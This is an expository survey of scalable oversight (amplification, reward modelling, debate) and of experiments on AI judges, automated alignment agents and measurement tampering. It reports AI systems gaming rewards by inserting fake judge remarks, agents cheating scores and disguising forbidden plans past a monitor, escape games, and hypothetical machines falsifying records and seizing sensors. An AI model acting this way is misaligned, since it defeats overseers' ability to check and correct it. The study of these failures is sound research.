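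Distillation saves the person from doing this every time. Once the model can answer the bottom questions, a person with ten copies of it gives an answer that rests on 1 + 10 = 11 judgements. After the model has learned to give such answers by itself, an answer in the next round rests on 1 + 10 × 11 = 111, and one in the round after that on 1,111. If all goes well, a single call to the model then replaces the whole tree. The model may find shortcuts instead of working through the tree internally, which makes it fast but means that nobody can check its answer just by reading the steps.

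Nobody has to define in advance what "better off" means, because the definition comes from how the person combines the answers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) describe the hope that the stronger model will have learned everything it can do under human supervision. They also point out that the method assumes a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. However, developers now usually give a model most of its abilities beforehand, by training it to predict text. Dung and Mai knew of no state-of-the-art system trained by amplification, which they attribute to the cost of having a person split up every task.

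### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds on a method that is now common. A user gives feedback on what an agent has done, developers train a separate reward model to predict the user's verdicts, and the agent learns by trial and error to score well with the reward model. The user has to keep giving feedback throughout, because agents learn to exploit a reward model that has stopped learning. Since the user judges only results and the agent works out which actions lead to them, the agent can find methods the user would never have thought of.

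Recursive reward modelling works only if judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues mention that this isn't so for yes-or-no questions, because someone who can't work out whether a pricing policy helps customers can't check a bare "yes" either. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to come up with.

When an agent's results are too complicated for the user to judge alone, agents trained earlier can help. Developers might first train an agent on a narrow job that the user can judge unaided, such as spotting packets that have shrunk. That agent then helps the user judge a second, which audits the prices in a single shop, and the second helps the user judge a third, which sets prices for the whole chain. Each helper has a narrower job than the agent it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each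 manager judges only the people who report to them. As the levels increase, the user does a smaller share of the judging and depends more on the helpers.

The helpers must also cover everything that matters. If none of them looks at packet sizes, the pricing agent may shrink the packets, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for what it leaves out.

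They leave open whether mistakes grow from one level to the next. Suppose that each answer at the bottom of the pricing tree is right 99 percent of the time, that errors are independent, and that a conclusion is right only if all ten answers below it are right. Answers one level up are then right about 90 percent of the time, those at the next level about 37 percent, and the final answer almost never. If a conclusion needs only six right answers out of ten, errors almost disappear, because the chance of five or more wrong answers is about one in 40 million. Amplification has the same difficulty. The reliability of assisted judgement therefore depends heavily on how the person combines the answers and on whether the assistants tend to make the same mistakes.

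### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game between two AI systems, usually copies of the same model. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems to win. After training, users can ask for an answer without running the debate.

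Suppose one debater defends the pricing policy and the other challenges it:

- The challenger says that customers are worse off because pensioners' bills go up.
- The defender replies that pensioners get a discount on Tuesdays.
- The challenger says that the discounted goods run out before most pensioners arrive.
- The judge looks at the stock records for a Tuesday.

The judge has made four judgements, one at each level of the tree, instead of 1,111. The other nine sub-questions never come up, because a challenger with a stronger objection would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. An amateur can't assess a professional's moves, but can get a good idea of which of two professionals is better by watching them play each other. This shortcut depends on rules that would seem odd between people. A debater who switches to a new argument loses, and a single flaw in one of an opponent's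 arguments is enough to win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explicitly likens the small tasks left after splitting up a question to the easily verified claim on which a debate settles.

Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program can solve problems in the class P by answering questions directly. If it only checks an answer that a powerful system proposes, it can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. Each extra turn in a debate adds another layer to the problem. With two turns, the question is whether there is a statement x that the judge accepts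 whatever the opponent replies. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

Adding up receipts shows where this power comes from. Suppose the defender claims to know the total of 1,048,576 receipts. It states the totals for the first and second halves, and the judge checks that they add up to the claimed total. If the claimed total is false, at least one of the halves must be too, and the challenger says which. The defender splits that half in two, and so on. After twenty splits, one receipt is left, and the judge reads it. An honest defender wins, and the judge has done only twenty additions and read one receipt. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

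The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy. Their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is the part that matters for human judges, and they say only experiments can settle whether it is true in a given setting.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

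In the receipts example, the challenger always knows which half is wrong, but a real challenger often won't, and a dishonest defender can exploit that. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. In their example, the defender claims that a large product of two primes is itself prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The challenger therefore knows that one of the ranges contains a factor but can't say which.

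A pricing policy could have the same problem. Out of a thousand claims about individual products, one might be false and conceal a loss that outweighs all the savings. The challenger might know from bank records that households are spending more on the same goods overall, but the rules require it to name the false claim. If it picks branches at random, it finds the flaw in one debate out of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. In the other 999, the judge sees only claims that hold up. Amplification is also vulnerable, because the person combines sub-answers that all look sound.

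One solution is to drop the zooming in. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater arguing for the right answer has the higher expected reward even if it can use only efficient strategies, so it no longer needs unlimited computing power. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the debaters must then write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the pricing policy, they would have to write out all 1,111 steps and have an answer ready for every plausible criticism.

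Their own protocol still narrows the question step by step but gives the debaters different jobs. The prover splits the question into sub-claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the number is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn. The prover gains if it was right about the direction, and the size of the gain depends on how far the estimator's number was from the one implied by its estimates a level below. At the bottom level, a person's verdict replaces the estimates. Later rounds count for more, so an estimator that gives a false number early and corrects itself later still loses overall.

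Suppose that exactly one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can express this by giving each sub-claim a 90 percent probability of being true and the conclusion that all ten are true a probability of zero. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks, the estimator was probably off by only ten percentage points, and if the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the error shrinks to about one point. The dishonest prover therefore gains very little, whereas it would usually have won in the basic version of debate.

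The protocol also rejects some true arguments. An honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion is little affected by small errors in the sub-claims. Formally, if each sub-answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose the ten sub-claims say that ten types of household each save money, and all are true. The conclusion that most types save money fails only if at least five answers change, so ρ is 2. The conclusion that no type loses money can fail if a single answer changes, so ρ is 10. Leaving aside constant factors, the number of debates that developers must run to get a useful training signal grows with ρ³ in a three-level tree, which is 8 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The protocol therefore helps a lot with showing that most types save money, but no more than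 random challenges with showing that no type loses money.

The guarantee has other limits. The bound on the estimator's extra work includes a factor of 2³⁰, more than a billion, when each claim is split into ten sub-claims. Splitting each claim in two reduces this factor to 64, but then it takes ten levels instead of three to reach a thousand claims. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, which is less reassuring if a system searches for the exceptions. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the first version's definition of stability that had affected the main theorem. These results all concern idealized debaters, and experiments are needed to learn what happens with real models.

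### Rewarding results or approving plans

Overseers can apply better judgement before or after a system acts. In Christiano's 2021 story, trainers mostly apply it afterwards, once they can see the results. Alternatively, an assisted overseer could judge each proposed action before it is carried out, and the system's reward could depend on that verdict alone. Irving and colleagues suggest something close to this, recommending one debate per action for systems that act in the world. Leike and colleagues have the user evaluate outcomes, although the user's helpers could assess plans too.

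Suppose an honest pricing policy would raise customers' ratings by two points over a year, while a policy of sending the satisfaction survey just after a voucher would raise them by five. If developers reward the system for the ratings, it learns the voucher trick. If judges discover the trick and punish it, the system learns to look for one they won't discover within the year. If the reward instead depends on the overseer approving the plan in advance, the system has to include the survey's timing in the plan, and the extra three points don't add to its reward. The overseer might still approve the plan by mistake, but the system gains nothing by making next year's figures look better than the overseer expects.

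This would catch several of the failures in the 2021 story:

- The adviser would have to propose the Ponzi scheme before buying into it. A debater paid to find flaws would ask where the returns come from, and could point out that they come from other investors' deposits.
- The factory that colludes with its auditors would have no reason to, because a good audit would no longer be what it earns its reward for.
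- The drones that give up a city in exchange for false reports could not profit from those reports. Nobody can hold a debate in the middle of a battle, however, so the overseer would have to approve the drones' general instructions beforehand.
- The machines that seize the cameras and data centres at the end want a perfect future record. A system whose reward is already settled has much less reason to falsify one.

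Approval in advance does much less about the security weaknesses in the sensors. An overseer would approve a sensor's design if no debater could find a flaw in it, and an obfuscated argument can conceal a well-hidden weakness. Eliciting latent knowledge aims to get a model to reveal what it knows about such a weakness. Earlier approval also doesn't solve the problem of watchdogs that always find something frightening, because the difficulty is in judging their warnings. Debate might help by rewarding an opponent who shows that a warning is empty, as long as a person can follow the exchange. None of these methods would change the race with China.

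Approving plans in advance can also rule out good plans that overseers don't understand. Leike and colleagues give the example of move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played in 2016. No human would have recommended it, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An overseer without help would probably have rejected it, and one with help would approve it only if the assistants could explain why it was good. A system rewarded for results can find such moves without anyone understanding them, but results can be slow. Christiano and colleagues point out that lessons about the long-term health of a transport system take about ten years to arrive, whereas an overseer can approve a plan the same day. A chain could combine both methods by using the previous year's results to improve its overseers' forecasts, while still rewarding the pricing system only for plans they approve.

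### Where assisted judgement can fail

Some questions may not split into parts that people can judge. Christiano and colleagues reply that a decomposition doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even 10 percent better than one copy, the model has something to learn from. But answering the parts must still help answer the whole question. In their experiments, a program split up simple algorithmic puzzles, so the results don't show that people can do this for real problems. Irving and colleagues worry about arguments that depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand. They also worry about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, since a debate follows only one line of argument. They suggest having a debater summarise all the evidence and letting the opponent attack any part of the summary, but they aren't sure that this works in general.

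The pricing question requires forecasts, which are a harder case. Suppose the defender simulates a year of shopping and, for each month, picks an outcome from the luckiest fifth of possibilities. The chance of twelve such months in a row is about four in a billion, but each month looks plausible on its own, so the challenger can't point to one that is clearly wrong. The challenger could answer with an equally plausible forecast in which customers lose money, but a dishonest challenger could do the same to a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

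A judge might also believe a falsehood, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A challenger may not be able to persuade a judge who is sure that low prices always help customers. Irving and colleagues list possible remedies, including taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to better judges, improving the instructions and avoiding questions that people judge badly. They also propose asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the last statement still changes their minds, the debate hasn't reached an answer. Irving and colleagues accept debates that end in honest ignorance, but warn that a successful lie could be disastrous. Dung and Mai doubt that these measures would be enough at very high levels of ability. They compare people judging debates between superintelligent systems to gorillas judging debates between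 people. They also worry that the debaters might collude against the judge. Irving and colleagues respond that one debater's gain is always the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other, but they concede that a powerful enough system could hack the game so that both win.

Finally, the trained system may go wrong even if the judge is right every time. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap. An agent that explores too little, or whose training stops too soon, may not behave as its rewards encourage. Debate training could also cycle, with both debaters becoming honest and forgetting how to expose lies, until one starts lying again and wins for a while. A pricing system that learned to propose plans that are good for customers would behave like one that learned to propose plans its overseer won't object to, until it met a situation the overseer had never considered.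 Likewise, a system rewarded through advance approval might still come to care about next year's figures.

The usual reply is to inspect the model as well as its answers. According to *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, inner alignment in recursive reward modelling depends on how well people can use transparency tools to prevent deceptive behaviour in both the reward model and the agent. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version of amplification in which the person and their assistants oversee the model whenever it changes. But in what they call an exploratory analysis, Dung and Mai judge that six of the seven alignment methods they compare, including debate and amplification, would be at risk of failing if systems generalized from their training in dangerous ways.

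### Questions with no agreed answer

All three methods assume that a judge with enough help would reach the right answer. For some hard-to-measure goals, people would disagree about the answer even if everybody knew all the facts.

| Goal | What a judge with enough help could settle | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Value to customers | Whether bills rose, packets shrank or shops closed | How large a loss to pensioners a saving for everyone else would justify |
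| Safety | Whether the police left crimes unrecorded | How much surveillance or unequal treatment less crime is worth |
| Living well | Whether people are healthier or lonelier | What a good life consists of |
| Good laws | What a law did to rents or wages | What kind of society the law should aim for |

Other goals in Christiano's 2019 essay raise fewer open questions of this kind. Whether people know more, rather than just feel more certain, depends largely on whether their beliefs are true, and whether investors really control their wealth depends largely on what happens when they try to use it.

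When debaters agree on the facts but disagree about how to weigh them, the outcome depends on the judge's values, and another judge might decide differently. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that two options are too different to compare, and would instruct judges to reward this argument when the debater can defend it, but debates would be useless if it always won. Christiano and colleagues accept that combining sub-answers in amplification involves value judgements, which they hope the model will learn from the person along with everything else. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow, and consider only one agent and one user. If the judges are the supermarket's managers, the pricing system will learn to weigh the pensioners' losses as the managers do.

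## What oversight experiments have shown

To learn whether help improves a judge's verdicts, an experimenter has to know the right answer and keep it from the judge. Nobody knows the right answer about the supermarket's pricing policy, so researchers test their methods on questions with known answers. One approach is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the people supervising it and that of experts. The non-experts answer questions with the model's help, and their answers are checked against the experts'. Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried it on question answering in 2022.

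Most debate experiments use questions with a known answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw. These judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

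Both situations occur in Christiano's economy. The adviser who buys into a Ponzi scheme has information the client can't see, as Khan's debaters did. With the pricing policy, the chain's own records may contain all the relevant information, but it is hard to work out what they imply. The newer experiments mostly study this second, harder case.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. The researchers asked 507 people recruited online about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each question had a true and a false answer. One asked whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief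 about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single adviser who argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

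Debate moved people slightly toward the truth. With about a hundred people in each condition, the 57.6 percent accuracy has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so it is not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the comparison group and finished nine points above it, but chance could produce a final difference of that size. The rise within the debate group is stronger evidence because it compares the same people before and after.

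Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting the judges talk to each other after the debate added nothing. Verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right three times in four, but they made up only 28 percent of the total. An overseer who can tolerate a one-in-four error rate could act on these verdicts and investigate the others further.

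### Weaker models as judges

People can't judge every example that a large training run needs, so developers often use another model as the judge, with mixed results. On the same questions, and without any planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly misses statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

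Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, propose an explanation for when a critic helps. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. A program could check every solution, so the researchers knew which were correct. In one condition the judge read only the proposer's defence of its solution. In the other it also read the response of a critic, which was free to agree or disagree. The researchers scored the judge from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

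In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised this score by between 7 and 16 points. In the remaining pairings it made no difference. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt. The critic helped only when two conditions held:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, for instance by trying the input that was supposed to break the program, and did not simply report that the critic disagreed.

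This is only a well-supported guess, because it rests on five pairings. It fits the idea behind debate, that the judge needs something small to verify. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because a system rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better on average with this protocol, while stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent better with debate.

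Irving and colleagues based debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Carro and colleagues found some evidence against this in panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate after it ended. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority with the right answer abandoned it 16.5 percent of the time, while judges in the minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, judges abandoned a right minority answer 11.1 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. Discussion favored the right answer only when the judges didn't share weaknesses, which is a reason not to have one company's model judge everything.

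### Overseeing a much stronger system

These experiments don't show what happens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with four games in which a model tries to get past an overseer. They had many models of different strength play both sides, fitted a line relating general ability to performance on each side, and used the lines to estimate the overseer's chances against a much stronger opponent.

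The experiments measure the gap between the two sides in Elo points, the unit used in chess ratings. The ratings for general ability come from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker side can expect to win about one contest in eleven.

The estimates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success are multiplied together. The table gives the success rate for each game with the best number of steps, at a total gap of 400 points.

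| Game | The overseer's task | What settles the result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | An answer key | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one player who is secretly against them | The secret roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious function hidden in a program | Tests of the program and its planted fault | 10.0% |
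| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | The opinion of a third model, which narrates the story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best in the table only because a judge who ignores the debaters still wins half the time. The trends as ability increases are more encouraging. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than reviewers did, but mainly because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

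Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified. The models deceive because a prompt tells them to, many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person, and multiplying the probabilities for each step assumes that the steps are independent. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how often real oversight would fail. The more useful finding is that the success rate depends heavily on the task, so an overseer who can choose what to check should choose something that gets easier to check as the overseer improves.

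### Training against a judge

None of these experiments used the judge's verdicts to train a system. A system trained on thousands of verdicts can discover what the judge gets wrong.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on school maths problems and rewarded them whenever a fixed AI judge, which could not see the correct answer, accepted their solutions. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57 to 91 percent while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 25 percent. Accuracy rose by no more than four points in any pairing. The better a judge was at the start, the less the training fooled it.

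A critic can slow reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the rewards.) The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

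Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined while the rewards kept rising. The model had learned to add fake remarks from the judge or a critic to its solutions. It did this in about 90 percent of cases when training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed there. A model rewarded for truly correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic recovered about 45 percent of the difference.

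The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the best moment. If accuracy stays at its peak as training continues, the developer doesn't need to know when to stop.

But Kenton and colleagues achieved this stability only after restricting the critic. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge found convincing whether or not they were sound, and it soon won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed the problem but kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. The researchers think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy also rose but the critic learned to win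 with spurious objections.

The prompt's instructions had little effect in the end, because the model learned to do what was rewarded. The critic learned to attack correct solutions even when one version of the prompt asked it to confirm them, and a solver told to give wrong answers gradually began solving the problems. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge, though its replies also consisted partly of capital letters and accusations.

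These models may have learned to win arguments, and their maths may have improved only because correct solutions are easier to defend. That may be enough, because the method needs true answers to win more often than false ones. Debate still beat the baseline when the researchers weakened the judge so much that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself, although this judge was less reliable than the stronger one. The researchers did not test questions without a checkable answer.

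### Letting AI systems do the research

If oversight methods still fall short, AI systems might improve them faster than people can. Christiano's 2021 story depends partly on how well people use AI for this work. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree, as one reports success and the other warns of undetected failure.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one known failing of language models at a time. The ten failings included deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (caving in to a user's opinion). For up to 48 hours, an agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and received a score.

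The agents could see the scores but not the test questions. For each failing, a method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour it had closed. A geometric mean penalises one-sided progress. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one and none on the other scores √(0.8 × 0) = 0, while an ordinary average would give it 40 percent. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

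For all ten failings, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When only a single benchmark was optimized, the improvements did not generalize, as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete scores. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 percent on automated audits, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

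For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failings, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after a little over six hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and partly reflects luck.

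The agents also cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The 2.4 percent figure is a minimum, because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

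In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute worry about research that has no clear measure of success. Their paper is an argument, not an experiment. Some research tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, but others are fuzzy, and human judgement is systematically wrong on some of the fuzzy ones. Examples are deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a strong one, and combining many studies into an estimate of how safe a new system is. An automated programme would need to do both before anyone deployed the new system.

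Training removes the errors that reviewers catch, so those that remain are likely to be mostly ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a research agent's reports contain 50 calculation errors and 50 errors about what a result implies, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second. Before training, they catch 45 + 5 = 50 of the 100 errors. If training eliminates errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 5 calculation errors and 45 errors of interpretation remain. The reports now contain half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 of the remaining 50, or 18 percent. Anyone who judges quality by how rarely reviewers object will think the reports have improved about fivefold.

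Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why errors in research by AI agents may be harder to find than human errors. Agents make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not look for them. Agents also produce far more work than people, which leaves reviewers less time for each piece, and some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes.

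Shared errors do the most damage when someone combines evidence from several studies. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all clear the system whenever it is false, that chance is at least 5 percent. Each study could be careful, given the assumption, and a reviewer who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

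In most sciences, later experience corrects widely shared errors. Physicists once widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments made them give it up. With AI, the correcting experience might be the deployment of a dangerous system. Oversight methods could help by splitting a fuzzy task into easier ones, but some of these would still need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also don't think existing versions of debate and amplification can properly recombine parts whose errors are correlated.

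The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite the argument about undetected errors as a reason for choosing tasks where fixed tests decide what works, and they list failings that nobody has yet built a test for as a limitation. It is still unclear how much of alignment research people can convert into tests before they need the answers. The 2026 experiment shows that agents can quickly work through whatever people do convert, but it provides little evidence about the rest. The argument about undetected errors would be hard to confirm by experiment, because an experimenter who can count the errors has detected them. One way around this is sandwiching, which gives non-experts tasks that only experts can check.

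### Goals without an answer key

This approach could work better for some of the goals in Christiano's essay than for others. Researchers could partly test whether voters understand a new housing law, because economists can later estimate its effect on rents. Security is harder to test, but a city could have testers report staged burglaries and see whether the police system recorded them, just as researchers plant faults in programs. For whether people are living well, there is no group of experts to check the answers, as sandwiching requires.

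Without an answer key, overseers also can't tell whether their method is working. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge, which requires examples with known answers. Kenton and colleagues could see whether a word limit kept the judge accurate because they knew which solutions were right. A city council could calibrate its debates on old cases where the truth came out, but the maths experiments give little reason for confidence that the results would carry over to open cases. A judge who can't solve a maths problem may still be able to check the disputed step, whereas a persuasive account of what makes a neighbourhood feel safe has no comparable step to check.

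Debate corrected people's ideas about supersonic aircraft, on which few of them had much at stake. Participants who were confident at the start gained about four points less than the unsure ones, though that difference could be chance. Prior beliefs would probably matter more on taxes or immigration, where more people start out confident.

These studies were also short. Participants read a few hundred words, and the longest automated training runs lasted days, whereas a police system that learns from residents' verdicts would have years to learn. In a simple model from Engels and colleagues, each round of oversight fails with probability p and a failure is permanent, so the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 percent failure rate, this falls to about one half after 69 rounds. The overseers' chances might be worse than this formula gives if the system keeps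 learning, since it can look for the rounds in which they are careless.

On the other hand, the training experiments froze the judge, which makes it an easier target than a real one. Developers can replace a judge once they notice that it has become unreliable, and Leike and colleagues assume that they will keep updating it. This works for an AI judge in a laboratory, but less well when the final judges are voters, because nobody can replace them and the system they are judging has spent years shaping what they read.

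The experiments give most support to a modest use of oversight, in which critics help judges reject specific false claims that someone can check. Several failures in the 2021 story involve such claims, such as those about the source of the Ponzi scheme's returns and the factory's missing revenue. If overseers mainly have to catch systems that corrupt records, as some of Christiano's critics think, results from code and maths are fairly relevant. They are much less relevant to judging whether a prosperous city has become a worse place to live. Even catching false records this way assumes that the critic knows the record is false and has a reason to point it out.

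## Tampered measurements, honest proxies and eliciting latent knowledge

In several of Christiano's examples, a machine has information showing that a record is false because it falsified the record. In others, no record is false. A supermarket chain that earns more by confusing its customers really has earned more, so an audit of its accounts would find nothing wrong.

In measurement tampering, a system corrupts a measurement so that it looks good while the thing it measures doesn't improve. For example, the street cameras show no crime because the police system controls them. In honest divergence, the measurement is accurate but no longer tracks what people care about, as when the chain's profit rises while its customers are worse off. One way to distinguish the two is to imagine an honest person with access to everything taking the measurement again. A constable standing in the street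 would contradict the cameras, but new accountants would arrive at the same profit.

### Sorting the failures in Christiano's stories

Christiano's essays of 2019 and 2021 contain both kinds of failure, and a few cases are mixed.

| Failure | What a fresh, honest measurement would find | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A factory colludes with its auditors | No revenue behind the excellent quarter | Tampering |
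| An adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme | A balance that the client can't withdraw | Tampering |
| Drones give up a city and let the enemy falsify its communications | An occupied city | Tampering |
| Machines seize the cameras and data centres | People dead or powerless | Tampering |
| Companies manipulate customers, capture regulators or steal | The same profit | Honest divergence |
| Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories | The same output | Honest divergence |
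| Police suppress complaints | More complaints if the system deleted some, the same number if residents were afraid to complain | Mixed |
| Police and legislators persuade people that all is well | The same approval, from people who are mistaken | Mixed |

The Ponzi scheme counts as tampering even though the adviser forges nothing. The fund's operators produce the false balance, and the adviser picks the fund because the balance looks good.

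In the last row, people are the measuring instrument. A survey may accurately record that residents feel safe, even though they feel safe only because the police system hides its failures. If an overseer asks whether anyone altered the survey, the truthful answer is no, so the overseer has to ask whether residents know about the unsolved burglaries.

The right remedy depends on the kind of failure. Tampering makes the record differ from the world, so a second, independent measurement can reveal it unless someone corrupts that one too. In honest divergence, the record is accurate, so more measurements of a proxy such as profit would only confirm it. The overseer needs a better quantity to measure, or better judgement about what the policy does to people, which amplification and debate try to provide. Tampering also usually requires a plan, and a system that plans to hide the truth has to keep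 track of it, so an overseer could try to get the truth from the system itself.

### Early and late corruption

How urgent this is depends on when machines start to corrupt sensors, which Christiano and Carl Shulman discussed in 2019 in the comments under Christiano's essay. Christiano thought people could probably build systems that really avoid killing anyone, by having them choose actions whose predicted videos people rate as acceptable. He expected that the videos would still look fine by the time things had gone wrong. Shulman quoted an earlier piece in which Christiano had argued that controlling what reaches a sensor is much easier than making the world good. A system might work with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensor, or put a copy of itself on another server to corrupt it.

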